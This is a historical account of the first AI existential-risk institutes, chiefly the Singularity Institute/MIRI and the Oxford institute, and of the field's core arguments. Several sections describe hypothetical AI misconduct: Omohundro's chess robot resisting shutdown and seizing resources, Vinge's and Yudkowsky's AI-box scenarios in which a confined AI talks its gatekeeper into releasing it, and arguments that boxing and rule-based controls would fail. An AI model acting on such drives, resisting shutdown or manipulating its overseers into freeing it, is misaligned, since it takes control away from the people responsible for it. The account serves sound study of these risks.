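# The first research institutes on existential risk from AI, and how a very small field grew in the 2010s

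## Existential risk and superintelligence as subjects before 2010

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Scientists and novelists had speculated about it since at least the 1960s, but hardly anyone was paid to study it before 2000. Two organisations then came to employ most of the people who were. The Singularity Institute, an American charity, began in 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University ran from 2005 to 2024. Over the 2010s, a field of university centres, charities and company research teams grew around them.

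### What makes a risk existential

The field took its central definition from *Existential Risks*, which Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Oxford institute, published in March 2002 while at Yale. The paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers extinction, but also a future in which people survive but can never again develop beyond some miserable level.

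A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. According to a review by Baum (2009), Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on such risks, put the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic exceeded that threshold several times over, and humanity recovered. In one of Bostrom's examples of an existential catastrophe, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

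*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar for existential risk needlessly high, so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. There is also a technical difficulty about what "potential" means. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should be based on lost potential or lost expected value, and whose probabilities should be used to calculate it. For a history of the field, the definition matters because it affects who counts as a member. Plenty of epidemiologists and nuclear strategists were working on global catastrophes in 2010, but few of them would have said that their subject was human extinction.

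In 2002, Bostrom tentatively ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. His subjective opinion was that it would be a mistake to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, and he gave no separate figure for AI. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help with the other dangers.

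### Good, Vinge and the mailing lists

Worry about AI is older than the general category of existential risk. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers mostly use the term superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

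Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. He mentioned the danger as a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist in San Diego, took the proviso more seriously. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first published remarks on the subject to a magazine column of January 1983. He wrote the better-known version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before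 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, including human extinction.

Vinge also argued that two obvious safeguards would fail. The first was to confine the machine physically. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. The second safeguard was to build strict rules into the machine. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. The first argument relies on an analogy and the second on a guess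 about economics, but both stayed in circulation for decades.

In the 1990s people discussed such ideas largely by email. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind, debated them on mailing lists such as Extropians, whose subscribers included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's 2002 paper came out of this community. He presented an early version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology charity. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked readers for comments and wondered whether the draft might become a Foresight white paper. In the acknowledgements he thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins, another of the Singularity Institute's founders. The journal that published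 the paper was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

This ancestry probably hurt the subject's standing in universities. Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* had a respectable academic press and 25 contributors, but Emerald's reviewer, who found it entertaining and readable, described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction".

### The basic argument

The field's subject, called advanced AI risk in this report, is the possibility that AI systems at or above human ability cause an existential catastrophe. The argument for taking this risk seriously has three steps: an AI system could come to exceed human ability, high ability does not guarantee good goals, and most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction. Good and Vinge had concentrated on ability, and other writers worked out the part about goals, mostly between 2007 and 2012.

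*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the Singularity Institute's own short introduction to the subject, added to Good's reasoning about how able machines could become. It pointed out that humans are the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent one that could. Nothing suggests that we are near the upper limit of intelligence. It also described two opposing pressures on how quickly a machine would pass us: each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy improvements run out first. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected AI to improve quickly, because if software is the bottleneck, there may be a glut of cheap hardware on which to run many copies at high speed by the time somebody writes the right software. This is plausible, but it is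 only a conjecture. Speed matters because it determines how much time people would have to notice and fix a mistake.

Bostrom (2012) defended the claim about goals in *The Superintelligent Will* with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Newcomers tend to resist this claim because they expect a machine clever enough to outwit everyone to also see that turning people into calculators is wrong. But by intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system could use great skill of that kind to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Even if there are moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

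The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It does not by itself give a reason to expect any particular AI to have bad goals, and Bostrom was careful not to claim that it did. That expectation requires a further premise, that good goals are hard to build in. Yudkowsky and colleagues held that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity through introspection. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that calculates digits of pi than one with a human-like set of values. In 2010 nobody had a system on which to test either opinion.

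Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made the best-known argument that AI systems would seek resources and resist correction. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He explained the idea with a chess-playing robot in his *AGI-08 Talk*, which he gave in Memphis in March 2008. A robot that is off plays no chess, so being switched off scores very badly against its goal, and it will act to prevent that. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if somebody gave it a different one. None of this requires malice or a survival instinct. Bostrom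 later restated the point more cautiously, as a claim about what many intelligent agents are likely to do across a wide range of goals and situations. He also disliked the word "drive", since most people have good reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it.

Omohundro assumed that an intelligent system picks the actions that best achieve its goal, though he gave a reason why systems should drift towards that pattern. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its energy, and a self-improving system would have reason to remove such flaws. This shows that inconsistency is wasteful, but not that engineers will build a machine with one far-reaching goal in the first place, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they will. Others disputed Omohundro's conclusion more directly, including Mark Waser,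 who argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make highly capable systems less threatening.

Yudkowsky concluded from the same reasoning that if a system protects whatever goals it starts with, the outcome depends on those goals, and a system with the right ones would protect them too. He and his colleagues compared such a system to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans, and the Singularity Institute's main ambition was to work out how to build one.

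### AI research around 2010

The AI systems of 2010 gave little sign of superintelligence or the risks it might pose. They were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Other programs filtered spam, ranked search results or transcribed speech, though the transcription was rather poor. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had a small but persistent following. It became the dominant approach only after a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In 1965, Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". But when Yudkowsky and colleagues listed reasons why progress might come sooner than people expected, they mentioned better algorithms,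 faster hardware, enormous datasets and insights from neuroscience, and did not single out neural networks.

Few professionals worked on human-level AI or wanted to predict it publicly. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 had badly underestimated how hard it would be, and repeated disappointments since then had made grand forecasts embarrassing. The minority who still pursued the goal had begun to call it artificial general intelligence, and held their first conference under that name only in 2008. Omohundro described his chess robot in a ten-minute talk at a workshop after this conference.

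Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to build a human-level system and that they could have little confidence it would arrive within a few decades. They argued that the high stakes and the uncertainty justified starting work anyway. Researchers had no dangerous system to examine and could not say what one would look like, so they reasoned about goal-seeking machines in general, using tools from decision theory, economics and evolutionary biology. This work cost little because it needed no laboratory, but it was hard to check, and a sceptical colleague could easily take it for speculation.

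### What a research institute needed

The literature on existential risk was tiny. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, and Bostrom (2009) counted only three serious books and one major paper on the topic in recent years. Baum was glad that the 2008 volume had chapters on AI and nanotechnology because, he wrote, these risks lacked strong institutional research support. Bostrom suspected that the subject was neglected partly because the technologies lay in the future, the subject cut across disciplines, and people dislike thinking about it. He added that markets will tend to supply too little of the work because lower existential risk benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing towards it.

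Creating research jobs on a topic like this requires a donor who will pay salaries for several years with no product at the end. The usual sources of research money were a poor fit, since grant committees tend to judge proposals by the standards of an established discipline, and none existed here. An institute could join a university, which would provide a payroll, colleagues and a name that journalists and officials recognise, but it would then have to follow the university's hiring and fundraising rules. A free-standing charity would avoid those rules but have to build a reputation from nothing. It was also unclear whom to hire, since no degree course trained people for the work.

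Two overlapping groups, the rationalist community and the effective altruism movement, supplied many of the field's recruits and much of its money. The rationalist community is made up of readers and writers of the blogs Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006, and LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members were interested in clear reasoning, and many had read the argument about AI in Yudkowsky's posts. Effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good, took its name only in 2011, and many of its early members cared more about global poverty than about AI.

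The work was of two broad kinds. Technical safety research is mathematical or computer-science work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and stay correctable. In 2010 this included asking how a program could rewrite its own code and keep its goals stable, work that led to agent foundations, MIRI's later programme on the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making agents. AI strategy and governance is the study of how societies, governments and companies should handle the arrival of advanced AI. One early question was how to avoid an arms race that the competitor least careful about safety would win. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to "seed" research of both kinds, and said their institute was too small to do it all.

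With staffs this small, the count depends on the method used. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one. A philosopher who spent one day a week on AI and four on medical ethics would add 0.2 to the FTE count but 1 to a count of names.

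## The Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) in the state of Georgia on 27 July 2000. They meant to build a self-improving AI themselves. The institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001 and relied entirely on individual donors in its early years, according to Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which quotes the institute's early web pages and tax filings. In July 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, but it dropped the project in 2003 after Yudkowsky decided that he had been solving the wrong problem.

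Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's argument that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. In March 2002 he played a confined AI, and Nathan Russell, a member of his mailing list, played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky talked Russell into letting the AI out, and he did the same with another gatekeeper in July. Two games with volunteers from a mailing list prove little about superintelligence. Carl Shulman, who played gatekeeper in another game in August 2005, later joined the institute's research staff.

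### When the purpose changed

The Singularity Institute was publishing on how to give an AI good goals nearly four years before it moved to California in 2005. In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, subtitled *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*, and the institute issued guidelines on the subject in the same week. Later accounts often say that the founders set out to speed up AI and turned to its dangers in 2005, but these publications suggest an earlier date. The institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 also gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", though charities normally file after the year ends, so the first filing is weak evidence of what the founders thought in July 2000.

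Yudkowsky's views changed between 2000 and 2003. Rice places in these years what Yudkowsky called his "naturalistic awakening", when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Someone who expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out right and wrong for itself has every reason to build it quickly, but hurrying could be fatal if that expectation is mistaken. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the goal of a Friendly AI should be, very roughly, to do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

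The institute's stated mission changed later than Yudkowsky's views did. In 2007 it became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". From 2010 to 2012 the institute said it aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, to foster a community of researchers, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

In early 2011 the institute's staff had still not given up on building a Friendly AI. Holden Karnofsky (2011), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed several of them that February. They told him their mission was ultimately to make sure that somebody builds a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one, and that they were laying the groundwork for a team that could cost several million dollars a year. The institute had also supported work on making AI more capable. Ben Goertzel, its director of research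 from September 2007, led OpenCog, an attempt to build artificial general intelligence that the institute helped start in 2008. In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea".

Preventing harm became the Singularity Institute's motive sometime between 2001 and 2003. The institute moved in 2005, but nothing else clearly changed that year. It revised its stated mission to reflect the new motive between 2007 and 2010.

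### California, Thiel and the Singularity Summits

In March 2004 the institute appointed Tyler Emerson, whose background was in managing charities, as executive director. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to technology companies and to people who had made money from them. Between December 2005 and February 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to a total of $100,000. He joined the board of advisers that February.

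Thiel also helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The institute held one every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York, with speakers such as the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The conferences covered the future of technology in general as well as AI risk. By 2011 they made a small profit.

The Summits were useful for meeting people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, wrote in an exchange of letters that the Summit was valuable for discussing and spreading the institute's ideas (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, credited it with bringing in Tomer Kagan, later a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity. DeepMind's founders also approached Thiel for money around the 2010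 Summit. It is less clear how many people in the audience left concerned about extinction.

### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and recruitment

The institute found many recruits through writing that was mostly about subjects other than AI. Robin Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it about probability, self-deception and AI. In November and December 2008 the two debated there whether one AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009. By April he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning well, and in February 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction with the same themes.

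Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to think more clearly would find the argument about AI persuasive, and that some would come and work on it. There is some evidence that this happened. The Visiting Fellows Program, which began in 2009, brought people to stay and work at the institute for weeks or months, and many of them had first come across the institute through LessWrong. Staff told Karnofsky that the program had almost paid for itself in donations. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had discovered it through the Harry Potter story.

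This was a cheap way to recruit, but it selected people who already liked Yudkowsky's way of thinking and did little to find managers. One person who knew the programme recalled in 2012 that its internal scoring system gave points for popularity on LessWrong and for conference papers, but none for improving how the organisation ran.

### Money and staff from 2009 to 2012

Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar became president that February. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the institute's tax filings and judged that it had done more in 2009 than in 2008 while spending less. He also found that Thiel and several other large donors provided most of the revenue. The institute's gross receipts for 2009 (all income before costs) were $631,794. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave its budget for that year as $541,080.

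In November 2009 Amy Willey, who had arrived as an intern two months earlier, discovered that someone had stolen $118,803, or 22% of the year's budget. The institute made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April.

The figures for 2010 are rough. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they were spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the income. Willey expected 2010 receipts to be higher than those for 2009. That winter Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts up to $125,000.

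Karnofsky's notes from the same interview also give an unusually clear picture of who was doing what.

| Person | Main work in February 2011 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Two popular books on rationality; contacts for a future AI team | $80,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Getting the institute's ideas into academic publications | $36,000 a year |
| Carl Shulman | The same, with Salamon | Not stated |
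| Peter de Blanc | Papers for an AI conference | $1,500 a month, with room and board |
| Steve Rayhawk | A position paper for the same conference | $1,500 a month, with room and board |
| Michael Vassar | President; a plan for expert panels on topics such as diet | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 a year |
| Jasen Murray | Running the fellows programme | $1,500 a month, with room and board |

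The first five people in the table were researchers. The other three ran the organisation with Michael Anissimov, the media director since 2009. The four annual salaries add up to $226,000, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, so together they account for roughly $400,000 of the $500,000.

Probably fewer than five researchers were working on how to make an AI safe, since Yudkowsky was writing books about rationality and Salamon and Shulman were trying to raise the institute's academic standing. The visiting fellows seem to have worked most directly on the theory, trying to model friendliness and improve a theory of decision-making. The fellows programme ended that March, and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it.

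The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using more funding. A year and a half later, Muehlhauser explained the lack of research by saying that, until very recently, the institute had had neither the money nor the interested people to start a proper Friendly AI team. Both can be true, because such a team would have cost millions a year, far more than the institute could afford, and a few hundred thousand dollars more would not have produced one. But in early 2011 the institute lacked suitable people, and a definite plan for using them, more than it lacked money for its existing work.

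The evidence for 2011 and 2012 is better on staff than on money. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011. He later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". In September the institute hired him as a research fellow and Louie Helm as director of development. Two months later Muehlhauser, who had no management experience, was in charge. Vassar left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that sold personalised medical research. Yudkowsky said in May 2012 that the institute's recent improvements would have been impossible with its earlier funding, which suggests that income had risen by then. Muehlhauser doubted that the improvements had needed the extra money, since several of them had cost very little.

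### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

GiveWell recommended mostly global health charities to donors, and its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. After the February 2011 interview, he continued the argument with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first call.

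Karnofsky posted his full assessment on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, who generally agreed with it. Muehlhauser said the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Yudkowsky answered one objection at length within a few weeks, and Muehlhauser replied to the whole post in July.

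### The danger of a supposedly Friendly goal

Karnofsky described a scenario in which the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the AI tries to maximize, was Friendly. A hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the argument. Karnofsky still put the chance of a catastrophe at over 90% if anyone switched the AI on.

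Karnofsky borrowed an example from Wei Dai, a regular commenter on LessWrong, of cryptographers who prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof contains an error or relies on the wrong definition of security. He added that the programmers' intended values might be disastrous even if they wrote them down correctly, or that the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world that showed only after it had begun to change things. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one could not be tested beforehand. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.

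Muehlhauser conceded that the problem was hard and added difficulties of his own. An AI's values might shift as it learned new concepts, for instance, or the idea of Friendly AI might be incoherent. He thought not trying would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain.

Yudkowsky objected to the number in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so, and asked how anyone could know in advance that a hundred able people would miss something. He also denied relying on proof to guarantee safety. He wrote that proving a program keeps its goals as it rewrites itself shows only that the AI might work, and that most of the difficulty lies in proving the right thing.

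Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky could support his confidence very well. Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky's 90% came from intuition, but he had no more evidence for his own claim that doom was guaranteed for anyone who tried without proofs. Karnofsky's general point about feedback seems stronger, since engineers rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt. That point counts against every plan for switching on an all-powerful machine. Muehlhauser replied that it would help only if there was a safer alternative, and Karnofsky thought there was one.

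### Tool AI

Karnofsky distinguished two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He argued that in almost all existing software, programmers can separate this calculation from what is done with the result, so they could build even a very advanced AI as a tool. In his view, such a tool would have no wants and therefore no reason to deceive anyone, and it could help people to design a safe agent later by experiment. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on this option and simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

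Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard in conversation. Some people said that a tool would need to go out and gather data. He replied that it could work from a fixed data set and recommend collecting more. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory, since using it would slow them down.

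Yudkowsky replied that the tool sounds safe only because the description is in English. He argued that no machine can examine every possible plan, so it must take shortcuts, and its suggestions will depend on those shortcuts as well as on what the user asked for. The tool must also explain its suggestions, but if someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool offered a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted.

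Programmers might then require explanations that people understand and that prove accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that the patient will almost certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also disputed the claim about ordinary software, pointing out that computers reallocate memory without anyone's approval and that trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. Other experts had not seen tools as the obvious answer either. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and other researchers favoured other solutions.

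Yudkowsky conceded that one part of the institute's work would become unnecessary if it proved possible to build a superhuman planner that never rewrote its own code, though he thought this unlikely. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he said that he did not completely deny that tools might be safer. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion, and Karnofsky's proposal depends on that gain.

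Karnofsky then tried to make the idea exact using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested that a program could calculate AIXI's best policy and print it. People could then question the program about the consequences, adjust its goal, and carry out the policy themselves once it looked safe. Yudkowsky pointed to a problem in the first step. AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining an enormous number of possible programs, and nobody can tell what the parts of those programs stand for in the outside world. Its designers could therefore tell it to maximise some feature of its input, but nobody knew how to write a goal about the world itself, even for a very simple simulated universe.

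This was the best part of the exchange because it turned a dispute about words into a definite unsolved problem. It shows that AIXI would make a poor tool, but not that every tool would be as dangerous as an agent, and Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise.

Muehlhauser made the more practical point that agents are useful, so there is money in building them, and even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh may build an agent. Later events support him, since companies that first sold language models for answering questions then gave them the means to act. But nobody wrote a central utility function into those models, which supports Karnofsky's complaint that the institute had taken one for granted.

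### Whether the theory would matter

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's theory would be useful by the time someone built an advanced AI. Less general systems might first change the world so much that the theory became obsolete, like a design for Facebook drawn up before the internet existed. Or the distinction between intelligent and Friendly might disappear in practice. The makers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, judged its intelligence by whether it helped people, so making it intelligent also meant making it somewhat friendly. He saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's concept would end up irrelevant or nonsensical.

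Muehlhauser answered that the case for the work did not depend on a sudden jump in ability. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks and will not necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds of a good outcome. He described a Friendly AI team as specialists who would judge which approaches were worth pursuing, including tools, without committing to one design. Karnofsky accepted that his criticism had less force against such a broad mission. But he said that donors can judge a narrow project by its results, whereas a group that promises to do whatever reduces the risk is asking for trust and needs a better record to deserve it.

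### The institute's competence

Karnofsky did not think the record was good enough. In his view, the institute had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his basic objections. Thiel and Kurzweil were publicly associated with it, but their Summit talks gave him the impression that they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil trusted in transparency and strong institutions. The institute published few papers for the size of its staff, who spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training. They seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, but they had few outside achievements to support this. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, but he compared them to a series of good essays on basketball, which would not prove that the writer could play. He also called the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

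Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them, and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said its leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. He reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees for the full amount of the theft and had recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff now checked the accounts regularly. He defended the years of outreach as the only way to gather the money and talent a research team would need.

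Muehlhauser was blunter in the comments on Karnofsky's post, where he wrote that he had solved most of the institute's problems by reading what experts recommended and asking people who had done it before. When he called the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation and had hoped others would, but they had not succeeded either. He thought the institute had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it.

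Some supporters had argued that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky rejected this argument, as did the institute's leaders, who thought the chance was not tiny. He advised donors who cared about extinction to set their money aside in a fund for that purpose and wait for a better option. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to build a replacement, because it already had donors, staff and experience. Later events supported Muehlhauser's view on this point, and Karnofsky eventually changed his own.

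The institute was already shedding some of the activities that Karnofsky had criticised. Three days before his post appeared, it announced that its rationality training would become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and self-reference, the mathematics behind a program that can reason about its own code. In December it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a Californian organisation that taught courses on new technology. In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

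## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013

The Singularity Institute agreed to change its name because it had sold its conference to Singularity University, which did not want people to confuse the two organisations. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The staff therefore picked a bland name, like that of a university department.

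Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, wanted to sell the Summit because he thought it had served its purpose. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he told supporters that after twelve years of mostly building a movement, the institute could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He wrote that the community was now large enough to supply researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. He set most of the proceeds aside for a future Friendly AI team.

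### Why the institute chose mathematics

Early in 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. They decided to do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI (2013) explained in April that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about AI risk, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

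MIRI could instead have concentrated on AI strategy. Its staff thought good strategy work was valuable but hard to buy, because few people knew enough to contribute. Newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written most of the existing analysis down clearly. Academics also tended to ignore such work because it was speculative and relied on assumptions they did not share, such as the orthogonality thesis. But a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without an opinion about extinction. As evidence, MIRI reported that the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of the institute posting it on its blog.

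At the end of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that many more researchers had now seen the problems, but that they had done less independent work on them than he had hoped. He kept to the plan anyway, and in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* he proposed that MIRI leave most outreach and strategy to Oxford, Cambridge and others.

### A staff of five

On 27 October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who had severely criticised the institute the year before, met Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky to discuss its strategy. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there, joined them. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy, but that he didn't really know what the institute was doing or why.

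Yudkowsky was about to write descriptions of open problems, perhaps on Facebook at first. Muehlhauser, Louie Helm and Malo Bourgon handled administration, organised workshops, looked for technical people to invite and tried applying for grants. Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, an associate of the institute, was turning a result from its first workshop into a journal article.

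At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Five people had been doing research for the institute in February 2011, before it dedicated itself to research. Muehlhauser defended the ratio of four administrators to one researcher. He argued that good administrators were easier to find and that they left the researcher free to do research, whereas universities load some of their best people with teaching and grant applications.

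### Workshops as a way to find researchers

MIRI used workshops to try people out before hiring them. It expected a small workshop to cost about $5,000, far less than a salary. It modeled the workshops on a week in November 2012 that Yudkowsky and Christiano spent with Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of whom, according to MIRI (2013), worked at Google.

The four of them worked on an old problem about self-reference. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four found a partial way around this. A system that assigns probabilities to its sentences can also make statements about those probabilities that are correct to within a margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

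MIRI held five workshops in 2013.

| Month | Participants | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | Three weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July | 8 | One week | Self-reference and limited knowledge of logic |
| September | 11 | One week | Decision theory |
| November (Oxford) | 11 | One week | Self-reference and limited knowledge of logic |
| December | 13 | One week | Self-reference and limited knowledge of logic |

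Thirty-five different researchers took part. Almost all were under 30, fifteen had doctorates, and three held university faculty posts. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications for future workshops. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year.

MIRI hired two of the participants as research fellows in 2014. Nate Soares had worked through several textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website to follow the mathematics at a workshop. Benya Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, had been an associate of the institute since December 2012. In June 2015 Soares succeeded Muehlhauser, who had left to join the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

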